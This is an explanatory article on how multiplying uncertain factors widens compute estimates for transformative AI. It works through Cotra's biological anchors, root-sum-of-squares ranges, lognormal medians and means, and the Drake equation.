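# How multiplying uncertain factors widens estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI, and what this does to arrival dates

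## Estimating a compute requirement and turning it into a date

Compute-based forecasting estimates when a given level of artificial intelligence will arrive. A forecaster estimates how much computation, or computer arithmetic, is needed to train the system, projects how much computation developers will be able to buy each year, and finds the first year in which they could afford the training run. The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast of this kind, said in an interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that such AI would make the economy double every two and a half years, instead of roughly every 25 as it does now.

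Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used an earlier, related method, dating human-level AI by estimating when an ordinary buyer could afford a computer as powerful as the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, repeats the basic objection that a computer also needs the right software, which might be very hard to write. Machine learning makes part of that difficulty measurable. Instead of writing the program by hand, developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correct it over an enormous number of examples until it performs well. This process, called training, takes far more computation than using the finished system once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that performs about ten billion operations to label one picture but took about a billion times as many to train.

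Training also takes data, researchers and experiments, but there are three reasons to single out computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, points out that many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power to run them on. Performance has also risen fairly predictably as training runs have grown. And computation can be measured in an agreed unit, unlike better ideas. Karnofsky notes a weakness of this approach in *Forecasting transformative AI*: a developer with unlimited computing power must still find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and this could turn out to be prohibitively hard. Cotra accepts this. She uses the date at which training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of arrival, and allows that transformative AI could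 arrive later, for example because of a lack of data, or sooner, if a collection of cheaper specialised systems did the job first.

### FLOP and orders of magnitude

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate. People often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as distance and speed. Carlsmith lists a 2020-era chip, the V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a price of about $10,000. Running at full speed for a year, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a single V100 would have needed about thirty years.

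An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so two estimates 3 OOM apart differ by a factor of 1,000. Forecasters plot these quantities on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies by ten, because the range is too wide for an ordinary axis. The estimates below include 10²⁴ FLOP for the computation a human brain performs while growing up and 10⁴¹ FLOP for the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with the evolutionary figure at the far end, the human brain figure would be less than a proton's width from zero.

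The logarithmic scale also suits uncertainty about the brain's processing rate, because estimates may be off by a factor of ten or a hundred either way rather than by a fixed number of operations. It turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying 10¹⁵ by 10⁹ means adding 15 and 9 to get 10²⁴. For the same reason, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. At that pace, a gap of 7 OOM takes ten years to close, and a gap of 14 OOM takes twenty.

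### The requirement and the supply

One half of a compute-based forecast is the compute requirement, the total FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the algorithms of a stated year. The definition must include the year because researchers keep reducing the FLOP needed for a fixed level of performance, a trend called algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates its scale: if efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10,000 top-end chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024.

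The other half is supply. Multiply the dollars a developer will spend on one training run by the FLOP each dollar buys, and the result is what Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* labels physical FLOP. Multiply again by the gain from algorithmic progress since the reference year, and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since the reference year

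Suppose a developer spends $1 billion at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, roughly the price that Cotra's figures for 2019 imply. That buys 10²⁶ physical FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since the reference year, the run can do what would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP with the old algorithms, so its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP.

Cotra treats algorithmic progress as lowering the compute requirement each year, and compares that requirement with physical FLOP. Others hold the requirement at its reference-year value and treat algorithmic progress as raising effective compute. Both methods give the same date as long as the progress is counted only once. In the second method, the probability that a transformative training run is affordable by a given year is the probability that the requirement is no larger than that year's effective compute.

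Forecasters can measure some supply-side terms rather well. Epoch AI finds that the cost of leading training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has been growing 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly, though the periods differ somewhat, so the comparison is approximate. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, or 0.5 to 1.8 OOM. If each rate held for a decade, the lowest and highest estimates of total progress would differ by 13 OOM.

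### The biological anchors report

The requirement is harder still, since nobody has trained a transformative system and there is nothing to measure. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as her evidence that some finite amount of computation is enough. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether transformative AI within ten or twenty years was plausible enough to spend money on. "The computation that made the human brain" has no single meaning, so she worked out six hypotheses about what the requirement would resemble:

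- **Lifetime anchor:** the computation one human brain performs from birth to about age 32.
- **Short-horizon neural network:** the cost of training a network of roughly brain-like power, where each useful data point takes seconds or minutes of experience.
- **Medium-horizon neural network:** the same, where each data point takes hours or days.
- **Long-horizon neural network:** the same, where each data point takes anything from weeks to decades.
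- **Genome anchor:** the cost of training a network of that power with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- **Evolution anchor:** the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons.

Cotra weighted the six anchors, reserved some probability for all of them being too low, and compared the result with the projected supply of compute. The published median was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance not reached until after 2100. She released the report as a draft, and in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, called its quantitative estimates "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. Later forecasters kept the report's structure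 but changed the inputs or added to it, as Tom Davidson did in 2023 with a model in which AI speeds up AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) classes all of these as compute-centric models.

### From a point to a range

The lifetime anchor has the fewest moving parts, so it makes the easiest worked example, although Cotra herself thought it unlikely to be right. It needs three numbers. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The third number is a penalty for the inefficiency of present methods compared with human learning, and Cotra put it at about 1,000. Her reasons were mostly comparisons. GPT-3 had read about as much text as a person would get through in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing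 the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience, yet neither came near to being transformative. Human-made devices also tend to cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She called the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. With it, the requirement comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s × 10³ = 10²⁷ FLOP.

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run that meets the toy requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is half the toy requirement, without adjusting for improvements in algorithms since 2020.

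None of the three numbers is known as precisely as the calculation implies. After consulting more than thirty experts, Carlsmith judged 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10²¹. The training time is much less uncertain, since counting 20 years instead of 32 changes it by only 0.2 OOM. An illustrative range for the inefficiency penalty is 10 to 100,000. Cotra's distribution for that factor was much wider, with a standard deviation of about 5 OOM.

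| Factor | Point value | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's processing rate | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 OOM |
| Training time | 10⁹ s | 6 × 10⁸ to 10⁹ s | 0.2 OOM |
| Inefficiency penalty | 10³ | 10 to 10⁵ | 4 OOM |
| Product, taking all the lows or all the highs | 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10³¹ FLOP | 8.2 OOM |

At the same price per FLOP, the bottom of that last range costs about $600,000 and the top costs $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

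But the last row overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes that all the factors land at their low ends together or at their high ends together. If the brain's true rate and the inefficiency penalty each have a 5% chance of lying above their ranges, and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 400. The 90% confidence range is therefore narrower than 8.2 OOM, but wider than the 4 OOM that either large factor would contribute alone. The table does not show where between those two widths it falls.

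The standard way to estimate the distribution of the compute requirement is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a random value for every input, computing the result, and repeating this many times. One draw might pair a brain rate of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 9 × 10⁸ seconds and a penalty of 20,000, for a requirement of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The next might pair 4 × 10¹³ with 7 × 10⁸ and a penalty of 50, for about 10²⁴. After 100,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results and discards the lowest 5,000 and the highest 5,000, leaving the central 90%. This range reflects the analyst's assumptions, including the easily overlooked one about whether a high draw for one factor should make a high draw for another more likely.

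Cotra's full model has more factors than the toy version and uses six competing hypotheses instead of one. She told Filan that its estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and described her uncertainty about the date as between 10 and 80 years.

How much of the 22 OOM span comes from multiplying individually defensible ranges, how much from links between the factors, and how much from disagreement over which hypothesis to believe? The span's effect on the arrival date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew by exactly 1 OOM a year, each extra OOM of requirement would delay arrival by one year, and at half that pace by two. But the growth rate is also uncertain, and it may be correlated with the requirement, since a problem that seems to need a great deal of compute with today's algorithms may also be one where better algorithms could reduce that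 need the most.

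## Why a product of uncertain factors tends towards a lognormal distribution

The toy version of the lifetime anchor multiplied two factors with ranges of 4 OOM and one with a range of 0.2 OOM, so the range of the product had to be between 4 and 8.2 OOM. If the factors are independent and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, the range is about 5.7 OOM. The few lines of algebra that give this number also explain why products of quite different quantities tend to have distributions of the same shape.

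Call the product X and its factors F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₙ. Taking logarithms to base 10 turns the product into a sum:

log X = log F₁ + log F₂ + … + log Fₙ

The usual measure of how much a term in such a sum varies is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. When the factors are independent, meaning that knowledge of one says nothing about the others, the variances of the logs add:

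variance of log X = variance of log F₁ + variance of log F₂ + … + variance of log Fₙ

This follows from squaring the total deviation, which gives the square of each term's own deviation plus cross-products between pairs of terms. If the factors are independent, the cross-products average zero, because one term's deviation averages zero whatever value the other takes, so only the squares contribute to the average.

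By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms approaches a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, even if the individual terms are not normally distributed. Here the sum is log X, so log X approaches a normal distribution. X therefore approaches a lognormal distribution, which is the distribution of a positive quantity whose logarithm is normal.

If the factors are independent and each is lognormal, their product is exactly lognormal, even with only two factors, because their logarithms are normal and a sum of independent normal variables is normal. The central limit theorem is then unnecessary. This matters in practice because forecasters rarely multiply more than about ten factors, and the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

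### Combining the ranges

A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so its 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Since the variances add, the squares of the widths add too. If w₁ to wₙ are the 90% ranges of independent lognormal factors, in OOM, the 90% range of the product is

W = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

This is the root-sum-of-squares rule. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* (Grilo, 2024) applies it to three factors whose 95th percentiles are each 100 times their 5th percentiles. The product's 95th percentile is about 2,910 times its 5th, a range of 3.5 OOM. Multiplying the three ratios would give a millionfold range, or 6 OOM, which would be right only if the factors were almost perfectly correlated.

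Four invented factors with unequal ranges make a fuller example.

| Factor | Median | 90% range | Width (OOM) | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| B | 10⁴ | 10^2.5 to 10^5.5 | 3 | 9 | 14% |
| C | 10⁹ | 10⁶ to 10¹² | 6 | 36 | 55% |
| D | 10⁵ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| Product | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ to 10³⁴ | 8.1 | 65 | 100% |

The widths add up to 15 OOM, but the 90% range for the product is only about 8.1 OOM wide, the square root of 65. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives an interval from 10^22.5 to 10^37.5. That interval contains about 99.8% of the probability, so calling it a 90% range overstates the uncertainty by almost 7 OOM.

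Squaring the widths gives the widest factor a disproportionate influence on the product's range. Factor C accounts for 40% of the summed widths but 55% of the variance. If research halved C's range to 3 OOM, the product's range would fall from 8.1 to about 6.2 OOM. Halving D's range would only reduce it to 7.9. Even perfect knowledge of A, B and D would leave the 6 OOM from C, so narrowing those factors has limited value until someone narrows C.

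The shares also determine how evidence about the product should change estimates of its factors. Suppose someone learns that the product is 10²⁶, 4 OOM below its median. The best estimate of each factor then falls by that factor's share of the 4 OOM, which is about 2.2 OOM for C and 0.25 OOM for D.

### Factors that spoil the shape

For factors that are not lognormal, the central limit theorem applies only if their logs are independent or nearly so, each log has finite variance, and no single log contributes most of the total variance. It cannot be applied if a factor might be exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm.

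A log-uniform factor gives every order of magnitude within its limits the same probability, so its distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale. The product of several such factors is still close to lognormal if their widths are similar. For example, if four independent factors each span 4 OOM from end to end, the central 95% of their product covers 8.96 OOM, compared with 9.05 OOM for a lognormal with the same variance.

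A dominant factor is a bigger problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide for measurement laboratories from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, warns that the normal approximation may fail when the input that contributes most of the uncertainty is not itself normal. In the four-factor example, that input is the logarithm of C. If C is log-uniform with the same 90% range of 6 OOM, the product's 90% range hardly changes, rising from 8.1 to 8.2 OOM. But the tails become thinner, because a log-uniform factor has hard limits. The central 99.9% of the product then spans 14.8 OOM, compared with 16.1 in the lognormal version.

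The shape changes much more if C has two separate clusters of plausible values. Suppose C is equally likely to be 10⁶ or 10¹². The product then has two peaks 6 OOM apart, and its median lies between them, where few outcomes fall. Readers given only a median and a 90% range would miss the two peaks. This pattern can easily arise when rival theories give very different values for the same quantity.

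### Running the example as a simulation

Monte Carlo simulation gets the same answer without the algebra. One trial might draw 10^12.6 for A, 10^2.9 for B, 10^10.5 for C and 10^4.8 for D, and adding the exponents gives 10^30.8, or about 6 × 10³⁰. After 100,000 trials, the middle result will be very close to 10³⁰, and the central 90% of results will run from about 10²⁶ to 10³⁴.

With this many trials, chance typically moves the ends of the range by only about 0.02 OOM, so for lognormal factors the simulation gives nearly the same range as the root-sum-of-squares rule. The simulation becomes useful when the rule's assumptions fail. The analyst can replace C with a log-uniform or two-cluster distribution, change nothing else, and read the new range and shape from the sorted results. The method also works for formulas that are not pure products, such as those that add two quantities before multiplying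 or cap a fraction at 1.

More trials reduce only the error from random sampling. If C's true range is 9 OOM and the analyst has entered 6, even a billion trials will not correct that mistake.

### Median, mean and mode

The median is the value the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the probability-weighted average. The mode is the peak of the distribution, loosely the single most likely value. In a normal distribution all three coincide, but in a wide lognormal they are far apart.

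A simple gamble, adapted from Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, shows how this happens. A player starts with 1 and tosses a coin 20 times, doubling the number on heads and halving it on tails. The most likely outcome, ten heads and ten tails, leaves the number at 1, which is also the median. But each toss multiplies the mean by 1.25, the average of 2 and ½, so after 20 tosses the mean is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Only about 6% of players finish above it. Runs with at least 16 heads occur about six times in a thousand, yet they account for 63% of the mean.

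For a lognormal, the gap depends only on the standard deviation of the logarithm. *One weird trick for estimating the expectation of Lognormally distributed random variables*, a short online post, puts the rule in a convenient base-10 form. If s is the standard deviation in OOM, then

mean = median × 10^(1.15 s²).

The post's example is a quantity somewhere between 1 and 100, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Its mean is about 141. In the four-factor example, the standard deviation s is 8.06 divided by 3.29, or 2.45 OOM, so the mean is about 10^6.9, or 8 million, times the median. The product's median is 10^30 and its mean is about 10^36.9, which is above the top of the 90% range. The product has about a 1 in 420 chance of exceeding its mean.

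*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, by Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, describes how the mode moves the other way. In the four-factor example the mode is about 10^16.2, almost 14 OOM below the median, so the product will almost certainly exceed its most likely value. This happens because the mode is where probability per unit is highest on an ordinary scale, and very small values crowd together near zero on that scale. On a logarithmic scale the peak is at the median, and a summary that depends so heavily on the choice of scale is of little use to a forecaster.

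Half of the mean in this example comes from outcomes rarer than one in 100 million, so a simulation of 100,000 trials will almost certainly contain none of them. Its average would typically be around a million times the median, an eighth of the true mean, and a large part of that average would come from the single largest draw. Romeo and colleagues find the same pattern in their sums of lognormal currents, where one or a few terms can dominate the total. The error in a simulated average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, and here a standard error of 10% would require about 7 × 10¹⁵ trials. The median is much easier to estimate, and 100,000 trials are enough to find it to within about 2%.

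The mean also depends on parts of the distribution that nobody has carefully estimated. Making C log-uniform barely changes the 90% range but lowers the mean from 8 million times the median to about 170,000 times. Both versions fit an expert's statement that C is "probably between 10⁶ and 10¹²", and the expert may have no view on which is right.

The choice of summary therefore depends on the question. The chance that a given budget is enough is the probability that the requirement falls below it, which is about 79% for a budget of 10³² in the units of the example. Neither the mean nor the median gives that figure on its own. The median is the right choice for an even-odds estimate. It also remains the median when the requirement is converted to a logarithmic scale, which will matter for dates. If supply grows by exactly 1 OOM a year, the median requirement corresponds to the median arrival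 date, but the mean requirement corresponds to a date almost seven years later. The mean suits cases where somebody pays the full amount, however large, and cares about the average bill over many repetitions. Few training runs are like this, because a developer who cannot afford a run does not pay for it.

### The Drake equation

The Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, is a well-known case where single best guesses conceal the spread of a product. It multiplies seven factors:

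N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, f_i the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and f_c the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable. L is the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. Plausible guesses often yield a large N, yet astronomers have found no other civilisations, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

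Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using point estimates. In their invented example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The natural point estimate for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 expected civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance that the galaxy is empty. When they instead drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

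Multiplying the point estimates gives the correct average here, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The expected number of civilisations is therefore 100 in both calculations. The mistake is to treat that average as a known rate. When the factors are uncertain, the median is only about 9, and a minority of draws with very large numbers of civilisations pulls the mean up to 100.

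They then applied two methods to the real equation. The first used factor values published by other researchers, whose overall estimates of N ran from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸, with 64% above 100. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew each factor at random from its published values and multiplied the draws. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of it lay below one civilisation, with a lower tail more than 30 OOM long. Recombining the published values gave far more uncertainty about N than there appeared to be from the published estimates.

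For the other method they chose the ranges themselves. They gave most factors log-uniform distributions, the widest being the one for L, which ran from 100 to 10 billion years. They were much less certain about the rate at which life arises on a habitable planet, and gave it a lognormal distribution with a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 OOM. The resulting distribution for N had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. There was a 52% chance that N was below 1, and a 38% chance that it was below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough to leave humanity alone in the observable universe.

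The result is not lognormal because one factor, the fraction of planets with life (f_l), dominates it. That fraction cannot exceed 1, however high the rate at which life arises, so half of the draws are close to 1 and the other half are spread over tens of orders of magnitude below it. With these inputs, f_l supplies about 99% of the variance of log N, so the product has almost the same lopsided shape, with a compact hump and a long, low tail. Seven factors are too few to smooth this out. Even when Sandberg and colleagues set the other six to the most optimistic values in the literature, with no uncertainty, they found a 41% chance that N was below 1.

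The failure to detect other civilisations also changes the estimate of f_l far more than the estimates of the other factors, as f_l's large share of the variance would suggest. They considered evidence ranging from a search of a thousand stars to the absence of any interstellar settlement. Depending on the evidence, the median for f_l fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for L fell by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the failure to detect anyone is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived.

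The exact percentages are only as reliable as the standard deviation of 50 OOM, which is a judgement about a process nobody has observed. The published values gave only a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, compared with 38% from the authors' ranges. The weaker claim that an empty galaxy should not be very surprising is much safer, because both methods support it. Both methods treat the factors as independent, though the authors tested two possible sources of correlation and found modest effects.

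A simulation also assumes that the formula is the right one to use. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, point out that a count of civilisations across the whole galaxy ignores how far away they are, and that people have been listening for only about 60 years. Even a perfectly known N would leave the paradox unresolved. They instead model the probability that a signal has reached Earth during its roughly 65 years of radio technology. When they varied the inputs over wide ranges, the median probability stayed below 0.42, even when they assumed that habitable planets are common. The median was below 0.06 if such planets typically take as long as Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to produce a civilisation capable of interstellar communication.

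## The factors in the brain-based estimate

Like the Drake equation, Cotra's formula for her three neural network anchors is a short product of uncertain factors:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that yield one useful data point. P is the number of parameters, and K and α determine how many data points a model with P parameters needs. Multiplying the data points by H gives the length of training in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the total FLOP.

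A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Epoch AI repeats an example of Cotra's in which a model uses 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it does about as much computation per subjective second as the brain does per second.

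The formula counts the computation needed to run the model but not the computation needed to run the environment it learns in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post that questions this omission, quotes Cotra's defence that supplying text, code, images or video takes very little computation compared with running a large model on them. The omission is riskier for a model that must learn in a detailed simulated world.

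### The model's processing rate, F

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is based mostly on the brain's low-level mechanisms, above all the synapses through which neurons signal to each other. Cotra cites his figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ firings a second. The low end of the range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, is the lowest firing rate at one FLOP per firing. The high end, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is the highest firing rate at about 50 FLOP per firing.

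He gave less weight to a method that scales up the compute used by artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex. He explains in the full report, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), that nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He still took the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range was not much too low, though some models of retinal neurons gave higher numbers. According to Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, he was looking for enough compute to do what the brain does, not necessarily the minimum.

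Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and raised it by 1 OOM, so the median for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Without such an adjustment, the formula would have given the same F in 1980 as in 2020, despite forty years of better algorithms. The size of the adjustment is a judgement. Human-made devices tend to use 1 to 3 OOM more energy than their natural counterparts, which suggests a large adjustment. Comparisons with animals suggest a smaller one. AlphaStar ran on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about equally impressive, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reasonably questions what common measure could apply to both.

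She allowed about 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side of this adjustment, compared with 2 OOM on either side of 10¹⁵ in Carlsmith's range. If both are 90% ranges of independent lognormal factors, the 90% range of F spans √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 OOM. About 70% of the variance in log F comes from the adjustment, so knowing the brain's processing rate exactly would narrow the range only to 6 OOM.

### The number of parameters, P

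Cotra derived P from F. In the networks of 2020, a forward pass (one run of the network on an input) took roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. She expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per subjective second. Synapses fire at rates near the bottom of that range, people speak and read at two to four words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second, which would take ten passes per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 10¹⁶ would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters.

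The midpoint of that ratio on a logarithmic scale is 10. Cotra chose about 30, or 1.5 OOM, because she expected researchers to use fewer parameters so that they would need less data. The median for P is therefore 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

For simplicity, she gave P the same distribution as F, moved down by 1.5 OOM, which drops the 4 OOM of uncertainty in the ratio between them. Unusual designs show that this ratio can vary. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters, while Google's GShard language model used only a fraction of its parameters on each pass. The omission is less serious than it sounds, because if all the other factors together had a 90% range of 10 OOM, adding an independent 4 OOM would widen it only to 10.8 OOM.

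### The data requirement, K and α

More measurements support K × P^α than any other part of the formula, but all of them come from models far smaller than 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Much of statistical learning theory implies that the data requirement grows in proportion to the parameter count, which would make α equal to 1. Experiments have given values both below and above 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI, supports an exponent of 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which covers a wider set of tasks, suggests 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to the OpenAI results, because they concern the data needed to reach a given level of performance, and chose a median of 0.8.

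Lukas Finnveden rebuilt her model and listed its inputs in a 2022 forum discussion, *PaLM in extrapolating GPT-N performance*. In his replica, α is normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. A model with 10¹² parameters needs a median of 10^11.2 data points, or about 160 billion, with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is 2.5 OOM larger, so it needs 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 OOM more data, or about 1.6 × 10¹³ points.

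These inputs give a K of about 40. Cotra used 1,700 in an example about video games. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which implies a K of about 300. The highest and lowest of these values differ by 1.6 OOM, roughly one standard deviation in the replica.

An analyst should vary K and α together. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the data requirement is a straight line with slope α, and K is the requirement for a model with one parameter, which nobody has measured. If the analyst holds K fixed and raises α by 0.2, the line pivots around that unmeasured point, and the requirement at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters rises by 0.2 × 14.5 = 2.9 OOM. If the line pivots around a model size that people have trained, the requirement rises much less, because the error in the slope is multiplied by a shorter distance along the axis.

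| Where the line pivots | Effect of raising α by 0.2 on a genome-sized model (7.5 × 10⁸ parameters) | Effect on a brain-sized model (3 × 10¹⁴ parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter (K fixed) | 60 times more data | 800 times more data |
| 10¹⁰ parameters | 1.7 times less data | 8 times more data |
| 10¹² parameters (Finnveden's replica) | 4 times less data | 3 times more data |

In 2022 DeepMind published new evidence on both numbers. After training more than 400 language models, its researchers found that developers should double the data whenever they double the parameters, which makes α equal to 1. They used this finding to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with less data. In the discussion of DeepMind's result under nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000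 times larger than existing ones would need ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10.

Finnveden put the new values into his replica, with an α of 1 and 21.2 trillion data points for a model with 10¹² parameters. The median requirement rose by about 2.5 OOM. Raising the line from 160 billion data points to 21.2 trillion adds 2.1 OOM, and the steeper slope adds only 0.5.

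Oddly, the Chinchilla result raises the estimate even though it lets developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. This happens because Cotra fixed the size of the model by reference to the brain. As nostalgebraist pointed out, she was in effect waiting for a model that takes at least a certain amount of compute to run, however good smaller models become. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested lowering the estimate of P to compensate. That seems right, since a model trained on more data should need fewer parameters for the same performance, but the formula has no term for this correction.

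### The effective horizon length, H

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that values from one subjective second to several years were plausible. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years to learn whether it was a good idea. Where a transformative model falls between these depends on what it has to learn.

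Cotra expected models with short horizons to do much useful work, such as answering customer service calls and completing code. But she thought a single model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do to transform the economy by itself. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. It might also take months or years to tell which of two very similar models learns better.

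She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward steps that they expect to pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Its quick tactical play made up for its mediocre strategy.

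Most tasks combine skills with different horizons, and small changes in the mixture can have very large effects on the average horizon. If 1% of the data needs a one-year horizon, that data alone raises the average to more than three and a half days. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction q of the data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 10⁹ seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, when q is 0.2.

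Cotra divided the possibilities into three bands and made H log-uniform within each. The short band runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium band from 1,000 to 10⁶ seconds, and the long band from 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds (about 12 days to 32 years). Her report gives the lower limit of the long band as 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium band. She described the bands as equally wide and gave the long band a median of about one year, both of which are true only if it starts at 10⁶ seconds. If it started at 8.8 hours, it would be 4.5 orders of magnitude wide, with a median of about two months. Epoch AI's summary also gives 10⁶ seconds as the lower limit.

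### One draw, and the medians

One Monte Carlo draw for the medium-horizon anchor might start with 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain and a factor of 20 for the adjustment, which makes F equal to 6 × 10¹⁵. Lowering F by 1.5 OOM gives 1.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Suppose the draw for α is 0.85 and the draw for the data requirement at 10¹² parameters is 4 × 10¹¹ points. The model is 190 times larger than that, so it needs 4 × 10¹¹ × 190^0.85, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ data points. With a horizon of five hours, or 18,000 seconds, the requirement is

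6 × 10¹⁵ × 18,000 × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 4 × 10³³ FLOP.

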